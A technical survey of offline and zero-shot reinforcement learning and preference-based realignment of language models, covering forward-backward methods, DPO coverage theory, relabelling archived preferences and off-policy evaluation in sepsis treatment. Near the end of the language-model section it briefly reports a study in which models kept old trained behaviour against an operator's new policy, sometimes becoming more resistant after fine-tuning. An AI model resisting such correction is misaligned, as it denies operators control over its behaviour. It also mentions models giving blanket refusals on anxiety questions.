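They tested only the second version with human comparisons. On a button-pressing task with 200 comparisons, it succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time, about the same as Choi and colleagues' ranked-list method at 70.0 per cent. On two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen, with 100 comparisons each, it scored 70.2 on the first, where the best alternative scored 76.3, and 89.0 on the second, where the best alternative scored 75.1.

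The pen results are weak evidence that the preferences had any effect. Yang and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the human answers in one pen dataset and 55 per cent in the other contradict the task's own reward, more than random answers would. A method that followed these answers closely should have done badly on that reward. For this task, the researchers had also added a component that imitates recorded actions, so the recordings may account for much of the score. Whether a frozen model can serve a real person's preference is still an open question.

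### What a short summary leaves out

Compressing the visits loses detail. Suppose B gives rooms 1 and 2 the same vector, (1, 0), and gives room 3 the vector (0, 1). A user who likes room 1 and dislikes room 2 supplies the reward (1, −1, 0). With equal amounts of data from each room, the two rewards cancel and z is (0, 0), which leaves the model with no information about what the user wants.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in the usual test tasks. Yang and colleagues fitted the true rewards with weighted sums of the numbers in B, with very small errors in all four of their environments. But those rewards depend on simple quantities such as speed, posture and position. A preference for graceful movement could be much harder to express as such a sum.

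Longer vectors can make matters worse, because most random training tasks become uninformative as d grows, as *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows. A robot's physics allows it to vary its behaviour in only a few directions, and a random z in a large space is almost at right angles to all of them. On such a task, every policy earns nearly the same return, and the small differences are easily lost in training noise. The paper proves that the average variance between policies' returns is the sum of the variances in all directions, divided by d. If the variances are 4 and 1 in two directions and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.1 for d = 50 and 0.005 for d = 1,000.

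Their remedy takes the training tasks from behaviour in the recordings:

1. Cut a piece of random length from a recorded trajectory.
2. Add up its features, with later ones counting for less, and scale the result to length 1.
3. Repeat this many times and fit a probability distribution to the resulting vectors.
4. Draw each training z from this distribution instead of drawing it at random from all directions.

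In April 2026, they reported that this raised scores by an average of 20 per cent on three simulated robots. It beat random tasks in 13 of 15 tests and about matched them in the other two. With 750 or 1,000 numbers in z, the usual methods almost failed on two of the robots, while the new method stayed fairly stable. Mixing random tasks back in generally lowered the scores.

The test tasks, such as walking, running and jumping, probably resemble recorded behaviour. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their distribution may underrepresent behaviour that is possible but rarely recorded. This is a drawback for a user whose preference is unlike anything in the archive, because the model will have had little practice on similar tasks.

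### Untried actions

Like ordinary offline learning, FB also tends to overestimate the value of actions that aren't in the data. This happens because each update of F assumes that the policy will take the action with the highest F·z in the next state, even if the data doesn't include that action. Since the model trains on many tasks at once, the error can affect all of them.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows the effect in a simulated maze. As the dataset became smaller or less varied, the predicted values rose, although the policies performed poorly. Jeen also removed every leftward action from the dataset and tested whether FB could reach two different goals. FB overvalued the missing actions and reached neither goal, while a version that lowers the value of actions missing from the dataset reached both.

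Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found a more basic fault in the trained networks. Many predicted visit counts were negative, which is impossible, and others were far too large. Their method, BREEZE, estimates the next state's value using only recorded actions. Its policy learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values for the current z, much as advantage-weighted regression does for a single reward. The policy proposes several actions and keeps the one with the highest F·z. BREEZE also uses larger, more flexible networks.

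Zheng and colleagues also reran two pessimistic versions of FB that Jeen and colleagues developed. VC-FB lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and MC-FB lowers their predicted visits. The table shows scores averaged over three robots, with four datasets for each, on a scale with a maximum of 1,000.

| Method | Full datasets | 100,000 transitions from each |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 366 | 193 |
| VC-FB | 341 | 211 |
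| MC-FB | 368 | 198 |
| BREEZE | 442 | 311 |

All four methods scored much lower on the small datasets. Pessimism alone helped only slightly there, and VC-FB did worse than plain FB on the full datasets. BREEZE did much better overall, though plain FB beat it 198 to 181 on one of the small datasets for the four-legged robot. The scores for the full datasets are somewhat optimistic because Zheng and colleagues regularly tested the policies in the simulator during training and reported the best result, which isn't possible with only offline data.

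### Uneven data

The recordings also affect which policy the model selects for a given reward, because z is an average over them. Suppose B is a single number, equal to 1 in a busy area and 2 in a remote one, and the user's reward is −1 in the busy area and +4 in the remote one. If 90 per cent of the recordings come from the busy area, z is 0.9 × (−1 × 1) + 0.1 × (4 × 2) = −0.1. Because z is negative, the policy prefers the area with the smaller B and stays in the busy area, where the user doesn't want it. With the same reward but equal amounts of data from both areas, z would be 3.5 and the policy would go to the remote area.

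Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in a ring-shaped world in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*. They collected data with a random walk, and the data were dense near the inner edge of the ring and sparse further out. They assigned rewards in the shape of a square, two circles or a cross, calculated z from the recorded states, and plotted the reward that z implied at each point. FB's plots were smooth blurs that mostly reflected where the data were dense. With the same B but different values of z, the plots showed all three shapes clearly, so the networks could represent the rewards, and the averaging caused the blur.

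They find a better z by estimating where each candidate policy would go. The ratio between the policy's visits and the dataset's, which also appears in the concentrability coefficient, follows directly from the trained networks:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi_z}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big]\cdot B(s,a)$$

For policy A in the three rooms, this gives 0.1 × (18, 9, 3), or 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Policy A spends 60 per cent of its discounted time in room 1, compared with a third in the recordings, so the ratio of 1.8 is correct. The algorithm uses the ratios to reweight the recorded rewards and adjusts z to increase the weighted total. It also penalises very uneven ratios and values of z far from the original.

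On 16 simulated control tasks, this raised the average score from 592.5 to 627.2. The score for a rarely visited corner of a maze rose from 165 to 225, but average success on a harder set of mazes and object-handling tasks rose only from 45 to 47 per cent. The calculation uses only recorded states, so it can correct for places with little data but not for places with none. Asadulaev and colleagues also found that fewer adjustment steps worked better, probably because additional steps exploit errors in the estimated return.

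### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some preferences concern the overall pattern of behaviour. Suppose a patrol robot chooses between two rooms each night, and the user wants it to visit both equally often in an unpredictable order. With a reward of (1, 0), the robot always visits the first room, and with (0, 1), it always visits the second. If the rewards are equal, every mixture earns the same return, so FB need not produce the even one. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example with one state and two actions to show that FB's family of policies may not contain the right one.

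Their February 2026 extension, Soft FB, adds a bonus for randomness during training. The direction of z still specifies the task, and its length now sets how random the policy is, from uniformly random at 0 to almost deterministic near 1. To meet an objective that depends on visits in some other way, the algorithm draws 1,024 values of z, predicts the visits of each policy, calculates the objective for each and keeps the best.

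In a simple test environment, Soft FB scored 0.90 at spreading its visits widely, compared with 0.37 for FB. On a task with a constraint, Soft FB scored 0.65 and FB scored 0.00, though the result varied widely between training runs. Both methods scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. On larger simulated robots, Soft FB also spread its states and actions more evenly than FB.

Bagatella and colleagues prove that for any differentiable objective, some z gives a policy as close to the best one as desired. But the theorem assumes exact training and unlimited vector length, and it gives no efficient way to find that z. The researchers also supplied each objective as a formula, so the experiments don't show how to learn one from a person's comparisons. The policy still depends only on the current state, so a wish such as "visit the left corner once, then stay away" remains a problem.

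### Humanoid robots

The best-known use of FB on a humanoid is *Motivo*, a model that controls a simulated human body. Its state consists of 358 numbers and each action of 69. Asadulaev and colleagues found better values of z for Motivo without retraining its networks. Motivo's training combined recorded human motion with new trials in the simulator, so it was not fully offline.

*Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes one policy, intended for real humanoids, that learns to follow many kinds of movement goals. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a policy that takes preference weights as an input, so the user can change the balance between following speed commands and yielding to pushes without further training. This is practical, but the weights cover only two objectives that the developers chose in advance. None of these projects shows a physical humanoid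 meeting an unforeseen preference using only old recordings.

### Compared with training anew

Yang and colleagues also ran OPRL, which learns a new reward model and policy for each preference. All methods used 2,000 computer-generated comparisons per task and recordings from a program that seeks out unfamiliar states. Each score in the table is an average over four tasks, and the maximum is about 1,000.

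| Environment | OPRL | Search for z only | Search for z and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged running robot | 276 | 424 | 622 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Four-room maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Searching for z, the only truly zero-shot method here, did better than OPRL on the robots but much worse in the maze. Further training made a large difference in both settings. Part of OPRL's disadvantage may come from its learning algorithm, IQL, which relies heavily on recorded actions and so may be poorly suited to exploratory recordings. Bendib and colleagues use a different algorithm to train a new policy on each task's true reward, and they treat that policy's performance as the target for zero-shot methods.

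The training time per preference depends on how many preferences the model will serve. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the initial training took about 20 hours and further training took about ten hours per task, though one hour was enough to outperform the best alternative on the walking robot. The initial training is unnecessary for a single preference, but spread over 20 preferences it comes to one hour each. The number of comparisons matters too. Cutting them from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score on the four-legged robot by only about 10 per cent, but 200 is still many more than the ten that OPRIDE used. *ABI* (2026) offers a compromise for people who already have a working policy. It learns one reward-free model per dataset and uses it to choose or adjust the existing policy's proposed actions, without changing that policy's weights.

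A model meant to serve any later preference needs data on every behaviour that someone might request, not just on one. Most recordings in the maze came from the top-left room, where every attempt began. For the goal in the bottom-right room, the score was 6 even after further training, compared with 53 for OPRL. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) deals with gaps by training several copies of F and collecting new trials where the copies disagree, but new trials can't be collected when the archive is fixed.

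## Can a language model be redirected with responses collected for another purpose?

Recordings of a robot are valuable mainly because they show where actions lead. A language model has little need for that information because its state is the prompt plus the text so far, its action is the next word or piece of a word (a *token*), and its next state is the longer text. The hallway problem, in which nobody knows what is behind a door, doesn't arise while the model only writes, but it does if the model runs programs or depends on a user's replies.

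Human judgment is in short supply. A model can write thousands of new answers overnight, but somebody has to read them and decide which are better. "Offline" is therefore used more narrowly here, to mean that training uses only stored responses and comparisons, although the model could easily write more responses.

### Learning from the stored pairs alone

The older procedure has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, then train the language model to maximise

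$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a response and r is the learned reward. The *reference model* π_ref is normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence grows as the new model π moves away from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the first stage. For any reward, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results:

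$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but Z is the same for both answers to a prompt. Solving for r and putting the result into Bradley–Terry makes Z cancel. The loss for each comparison is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

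where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). This is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. In the original tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the two-stage procedure on summaries, dialogue and control of sentiment.

Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves the probability of the rejected one, so their ratio grows fourfold. With β = 1, the predicted chance of the person's choice is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. With β = 0.1, it is only 0.53, and raising it to 0.80 would require the ratio to grow about a millionfold. A small β therefore lets the comparisons move the model far from the reference.

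The loss includes only the two stored responses. Suppose an archive holds two answers to a question about boiling eggs, one of 300 words and one of 400. A new user wants short answers, so someone relabels the pair in favour of the 300-word answer. The model can also write a 30-word answer, but the loss doesn't include it because it isn't in the archive.

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model 1 | Trained model 2 |
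|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words, chosen | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 400 words, rejected | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 30 words, not stored | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both trained models have the same loss, because the ratio between the stored answers' probabilities has grown fourfold in each. The user would like the second model far more, but the loss would be the same even if the unstored answer were gibberish.

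The choice of reference model also matters for reuse. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the stored responses. If it isn't available, they first train a model to imitate the preferred responses and use that as the reference. When the preference has changed, the preferred responses have to be chosen using the new labels, or this step will train the model toward the old preference.

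### Why fresh responses help

In the two-stage procedure, the reward model learns from the same archive, but it then scores new responses written by the language model, without anyone supplying more judgments. In the egg example, the reference model writes the 30-word answer one time in five, so the reward model scores that answer, correctly or not, and training can respond to the score.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, offer one explanation, based on coverage, of why training with fresh responses can work better than training on stored pairs alone. Their *global coverage* condition requires, for every policy π,

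$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

The bound must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the same bizarre answer, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. If it gives each token of a 50-token response a probability of 0.1, C_glo is at least 10⁵⁰. *Local coverage* requires the same kind of bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

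They prove that DPO needs the global condition and that the local condition is enough for the two-stage procedure. In both cases the shortfall is at most on the order of C√ε, where C is the relevant coverage constant and ε is the reward's average squared error on the reference model's responses.

Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model writes only the first two. Suppose DPO underestimates the reward of both by only 0.01. With β = 0.1, the policy gives each of them e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of its ideal probability. The remaining 10 per cent or so goes to the third response, which does not appear in the data. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so the policy's value under the training objective is minus infinity.

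That infinity comes from the penalty, not from how bad the third response is. A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so the practical danger is a very large ratio. The two-stage procedure limits this danger by measuring the divergence on responses that the current model writes. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β. Song and colleagues acknowledge that individual ratios can still be exponentially large within this limit, so even the local constant may be large.

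HyPO, a hybrid method, adds fresh responses to DPO without adding judgments. It uses the DPO loss on stored pairs and a KL penalty on text the model has just written. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4 per cent with DPO to 50.5 per cent with HyPO, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still did worse on summaries than published results for the two-stage procedure, so a reward model's scores for fresh text seem to add something that a KL penalty can't.

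A model can learn to favor a response that is missing from its training data, because responses share features. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and the two-stage procedure still made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses although it had no information about their quality. A model might therefore learn brevity from an archive of long answers if it has already learned length as a feature, but the archive alone doesn't guarantee this.

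### Newer results on coverage

The penalty for leaving the reference model also makes the problem easier in one respect, because data that cover the reference model cover the best policy too. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive this from the formula for the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that policy makes any response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does, where β is the weight on the penalty.

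Pessimism, which most earlier guarantees for offline learning relied on, is unnecessary here. It is enough to fit the reward to the stored comparisons and use the policy that is best for that estimate, an approach called *greedy sampling*. The number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This result doesn't contradict the three-response example, because a policy derived from a bounded reward can't put probability on a response the reference model never writes.

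Under Bradley–Terry, the bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to (6/β)e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 for β = 1 and about 80 billion for β = 0.1. A large β therefore gives a useful guarantee, but it also keeps the model close to the reference model. If the reference model gives a short answer once in 1,000 times, the best policy at β = 1 gives one at most 2.7 times in 1,000. The simulations provide little evidence about offline use because they had only six actions and collected new comparisons throughout.

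The bound also contains a coverage coefficient that compares the reference model with the models that generated the archived responses. The coefficient is smallest when the reference model generated them, and it can be much larger when they were collected from other models for another purpose.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when coverage can change during training. In *on-policy* DPO, the current model writes a batch of response pairs, a judge labels them, and training on the batch produces the next model. Each round brings the model closer to the target, so the next batch contains more responses of the relevant kind.

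Let C measure how badly the starting model covers the target, and let R bound how far away the target can be. For problems with known features, offline training needs at least about C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. On-policy training needs about R²/ε² or C ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, offline training needs a million comparisons and on-policy training needs about 39,000. The first on-policy batch still needs about C comparisons, because it also comes from the starting model.

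In the chat experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model started with a win rate of 32.0 per cent on a benchmark that corrects for answer length. DPO without fresh data raised this to 41.3 per cent after three passes, while three on-policy rounds reached 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent. Training without fresh data therefore beat the first on-policy round and achieved about two thirds of the gain from all three. On a summarisation task, DPO without fresh data fared worse, levelling off early and then declining, even though the model being trained had written the stored responses.

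Kim and colleagues used a reward model to label each new batch of responses, so people didn't have to read any of them. But a model trained on those labels ends up with the reward model's preferences, and a reward model fitted to old labels will judge new responses by the old standard. New responses therefore help someone with a new preference only if they are labeled according to that preference.

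They also prove that two rounds are enough, regardless of C, if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of prompts and responses designed in advance to be as informative as possible. An offline collection can therefore be very good if someone designs it for learning, but archives collected for another purpose rarely meet that standard.

### Giving old pairs new labels

The experiments so far kept the same preference. When the preference changes, the first thing to check is whether the old labels are still right. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written for an ideal AI model about 22 months earlier, and 488 (92 per cent) agreed that the text still represented their preferences. This may overestimate how stable their preferences were, since people may be inclined to endorse their own words. The instructions also concerned broad principles, which probably change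 less than tastes in length or tone.

If preferences drift slowly, recent comparisons should get more weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* does this by discounting older comparisons in the DPO loss. With a monthly factor of 0.9, for example, a comparison from a year ago counts 0.28 times as much as one from today. But discounting can't help on the day a company changes its policy, when every stored comparison reflects the old one.

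A sudden change is the case that Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, address. The obvious approach is to reverse the label whenever the old winner breaks the new rule. They call this a false dichotomy, because the old loser may break the rule too. Their method, TRACE, has a stronger language model check both responses against the new policy and then treats the pair accordingly:

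| Old winner | Old loser | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | Follows it | Reverse the label and train with a DPO-style loss |
| Breaks the rule | Breaks it | Make both less likely, or write a new response and prefer it to the old winner |
| Follows the rule | Either | Keep the model close to its earlier behaviour |

TRACE also gives more weight to pairs whose updates point in the same direction as the overall change. It measures this with the dot product of the two gradients.

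The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about safe answers. One change of policy replaced blanket refusals to discuss anxiety with supportive advice. In the 2026 version of the paper, Sen Sharma and colleagues report that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the new policy in 70.7 per cent of its responses after TRACE. A simpler method using DPO and the same judge reached 52.2 per cent, and TRACE reached 58.1 per cent when the pairs were not sorted. Removing the third treatment raised agreement with the new policy slightly, to 71.5 per cent, but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 70.2 to 64.1.

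These percentages come from the automated policy judge, so they partly measure how well the model learned that judge's tendencies. The blind human evaluation is better evidence, and it shows that reinterpreting the archive was clearly useful but did not match annotating it again. On the safety data, people preferred TRACE to an established unlearning method in 81.8 per cent of comparisons, but they preferred a model trained on fully relabelled data to TRACE in 68.2 per cent. On a synthetic dataset, they preferred the model trained on relabelled data to TRACE in 74.6 per cent of comparisons.

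New labels may sometimes be better than the originals. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compares human choices with labels computed from scores for each response. Where the two disagreed, training on the computed labels gave better results. That experiment was about general quality, though, so it is weak evidence about scoring an unusual preference.

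### When both stored answers are too long

Relabelling is of limited use in the egg example if the new rule is "at most 50 words", because both stored answers break it. Reversing the label would be pointless, since the preferred answer would still be too long. Training could make both answers less likely, but that wouldn't indicate which answers should become more likely.

Training a reward model on the relabelled pair leaves a different ambiguity. One reward model might subtract a point for every 100 words, while another might subtract a point for every 100 words above or below an ideal length of 300. Both score the 300-word answer one point higher than the 400-word answer, so both give the new label a probability of 0.73. But with β = 1, the formula for the best policy gives very different policies for the two reward models.

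| Answer | Reference probability | Reward if shorter is always better | Resulting probability | Reward if 300 words is ideal | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 0.40 | −3.0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 400 words | 0.40 | −4.0 | 0.04 | −1.0 | 0.26 |
| 30 words | 0.20 | −0.3 | 0.84 | −2.7 | 0.02 |

More pairs of long answers might not settle the matter if none is much shorter than 300 words. A single comparison between the 30-word and 300-word answers would be far more informative, and the model can write the short answer with very little compute. This is like showing a user an imagined clip, except that the user sees the actual output rather than a prediction of it.

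TRACE's optional step does much the same by writing a compliant response and pairing it with the old winner. In the experiments, a language model wrote these corrections and nobody checked them. A length rule is easy to check automatically, but a 30-word answer can still be wrong or leave out something the cook needs to know. The step also goes beyond strictly offline training, because its most valuable example was never in the archive.

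### Changing the weight of each quality

Some archives, such as HelpSteer2, contain separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity instead of a single verdict. Suppose answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, and answer B scores 3 and 1. A user who cares only about helpfulness prefers A. A user who subtracts half a point for each point of verbosity prefers B, because A totals 2 and B totals 2.5. The label can be reversed using the existing ratings, without anyone reading the answers again.

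*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turns HelpSteer2 into a test of this kind by setting different target levels for the five qualities. A language model predicts each response's ratings, and a simple rule picks the response whose predicted ratings are closest to the target. The method chooses among existing responses, so if they were all long, it would still pick a long one.

Ratings also limit what a user can ask for. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) runs its tests on UltraFeedback, a dataset with 64,000 prompts that rates responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A user who wants brevity can't ask for it by weighting those four ratings. One of the paper's baselines trains a model on a fixed weighted sum of several reward models. The same reward models can be used for many users, but each new set of weights requires another training run.

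A model can avoid retraining for a new preference by taking the preference weights as an input. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) represent a preference as a direction in a plane, with helpfulness on one axis and verbosity on the other. Training data usually contain only a limited range of directions. Mao and colleagues call the rest the *preference coverage gap*. A model may answer poorly for these directions even though it accepts the corresponding weights.

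The remedy, applied while the model is in use, is to pick several directions near the user's, have the model generate a response for each, and keep the one that scores best on the user's own direction. In its best result across three kinds of training and three datasets, this beat generating equally many responses for the user's exact direction 69 per cent of the time on rare preferences. The accompanying theorem adds little support, since it assumes that nearby directions produce better candidates.

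The method also depends on the scores changing gradually with direction. On HelpSteer2, turning the direction by 5 or 10 degrees produced scores that correlated with the originals at 0.98 to 0.99. Mao and colleagues warn that this can fail for hard thresholds, so the method suits a preference like "fairly short" better than one like "never more than 50 words".

### Combining models instead of data

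Trained models can be reused too. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) builds a teaching signal from existing models and trains a model to follow it. A second version adds a small adapter layer so that the degree of realignment can vary during use. The paper applies the framework to making reasoning more efficient and to balancing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

*REAR* (2026) needs only one model, run with and without the user's stated preference. It treats the difference between the two as the effect of the preference and multiplies that effect by an adjustable factor λ. Up to a constant, the new score of an answer is

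$$(1-\lambda)\log \pi(y \mid x) + \lambda \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{preference})$$

At λ = 1 this is the model's ordinary response to the request. Suppose the model normally gives a short answer 20 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the time when asked to be brief. With λ = 2, the short answer has a weight of 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8 and the long one 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45, so the short answer's share rises to 64 per cent. This requires no archive of brief answers, because the model already gives short answers more often when asked. If the request had no effect on the model's probabilities, no value of λ would create one.

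Developers can test whether a model responds to a changed preference. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check for reward models that take a user's earlier comparisons as input when judging a new pair of responses. The check reverses some of the earlier labels, leaves every response unchanged, and keeps only cases where the reversal implies the opposite answer for the new pair. If the prediction stays the same, the labels have too little influence on the model. The test resembles training a robot on a negated reward to find out whether the reward matters.

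Behaviour from earlier training can also persist despite more direct efforts to change it. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) measures how far it persists when an operator, the business deploying the model, sets a policy that contradicts it. Neither written instructions nor a light form of fine-tuning reliably removed the old behaviour, and in some conditions fine-tuning made the model more resistant to the new policy.

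## Does learning without trial and error make the result safe?

An offline learner can't hurt a patient or break a robot during training, because it takes no actions. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that researchers turned to offline learning because trial and error is unacceptable in surgery or intensive care. But the protection ends when someone uses the policy, which may be the first time anyone has tried its particular sequence of actions. The policy may assign very high values to some actions when the data can't show that those values are wrong.

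An engineer would normally try the policy out before relying on it. If new trials are too dangerous, the engineer has to use old records for testing as well as training.

### Testing a policy on another policy's records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced. The most direct method, *importance sampling*, averages the recorded returns but gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often:

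$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

G_i is the return of trajectory i, π is the new policy and π_D is the behaviour policy.

Suppose a treatment has three steps, and at each step the new policy always takes an action that the old one took with probability 0.1. A record that differs from the new policy at any step has a weight of zero. About 10 of 10,000 records match at all three steps, and each has a weight of 1/0.1³, or 1,000. If six of those ten patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 6 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.6. One more matching survivor would raise it to 0.7. Thirteen matching records with 11 survivors would give 1.1, which is impossible for a survival rate.

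*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, so the last estimate becomes 11/13, or 0.85. This method introduces a small bias but prevents the estimate from exceeding 1. The estimate is still based on 13 patients.

| Chance of a match at each step | Expected matches in 10,000 records | Weight of each match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,290 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 8 |
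| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 125,000 |

In the last row, usually no record matches, and the plain estimate is then zero no matter how good the policy is. This check becomes weaker as the new preference departs further from old behaviour.

Longer tasks make it weaker still. Jiang and Xie bound the error, as a fraction of the largest possible return, by a multiple of √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, H is the number of steps and n is the number of records. For C = 10 and 10,000 records, the square root is about 0.3 for three steps and 3 for five, so the bound is useless at five steps. They note that some commercial systems deliberately make a few random choices so that their logs can be used to test later policies. Doctors don't choose treatments at random or record the probability of each choice, so in medicine somebody also has to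 estimate π_D.

### Predicting the value instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* doesn't need whole trajectories that match. It estimates the value of a fixed policy by repeatedly fitting a function Q to the recorded transitions:

$$Q_k(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_{k-1}(s',a')$$

This resembles the value equation used for learning, but it averages over the actions of the policy under test instead of taking the maximum. In the three-step example, about 1,000 records contain the new policy's action at each step. If earlier actions don't affect later states, all of these records are useful. But if each new state is reachable only through the preferred action, the number of useful records falls to 100 at the second step and 10 at the third.

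The weakness is again extrapolation. If no record contains the new policy's action in some state, the records provide no way to check that action's fitted value.

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from such a prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For one decision, each record contributes

$$\hat V(s) + w\,\big(r - \hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

where V̂ is the predicted value of the new policy and Q̂ is the predicted value of the recorded action. Suppose a new policy gives every patient a drug that doctors gave to 10 per cent of patients. A model predicts that 70 per cent will survive with the drug, but of the 1,000 patients out of 10,000 who received it, only 600 survived. Each of these has a weight of 10, so the average correction is 10 × (600 − 700) / 10,000 = −0.1, and the estimate becomes 0.6.

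If the prediction had been right, the correction would have averaged zero even with the wrong weights. The method therefore needs only one of its two ingredients to be correct. If both are wrong, for instance because someone estimated the doctors' probability at 20 per cent and the weight was 5, the result is 0.65. For several steps the formula becomes

$$\hat G_t = \hat V(s_t) + w_t\big(r_t + \gamma \hat G_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

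The weights multiply again along the trajectory, so much of the original problem returns in long tasks. Jiang and Xie note that the doubly robust and weighted versions need a broadly similar amount of data to plain importance sampling.

All these methods also take the reward as given, so whether it matches the user's preference has to be tested separately. If a reward model learned from ten comparisons favours spinning a robot's arm, a perfect off-policy estimate will show only that the policy earns a high reward by spinning it.

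### What the doctors knew

These methods can also go wrong when doctors acted on something they noticed but didn't record in the patient's file. An unrecorded factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome is called a *hidden confounder*.

Suppose a drug has no effect. Half the patients look frail to their doctors, but nobody records this. Of the frail patients, 60 per cent die, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Doctors give the drug to 80 per cent of the frail patients and 20 per cent of the others. Mortality is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 per cent among treated patients and 28 per cent among untreated patients.

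The drug appears to increase deaths, so all three methods of evaluation would predict 28 per cent mortality for a policy that never gives it, although the true figure would be 40 per cent. Adding patients would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error, and neither would changing the reward. A treatment can just as easily look safer than it is if doctors reserve it for patients they think can tolerate it.

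### Sepsis, from the AI Clinician to vasopressin

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses for a particular patient are uncertain. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, which learned to recommend doses of both from intensive care records. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the ones it recommended.

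That association could have other explanations. For example, patients who are easy to treat might be more likely both to receive the recommended doses and to survive. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues urged researchers to ask whether an algorithm has the information that doctors acted on, how many records are relevant to the new policy, and whether the policy will behave as intended with future patients. Even a database of thousands of patients may include only a handful who received anything like the proposed sequence of treatments.

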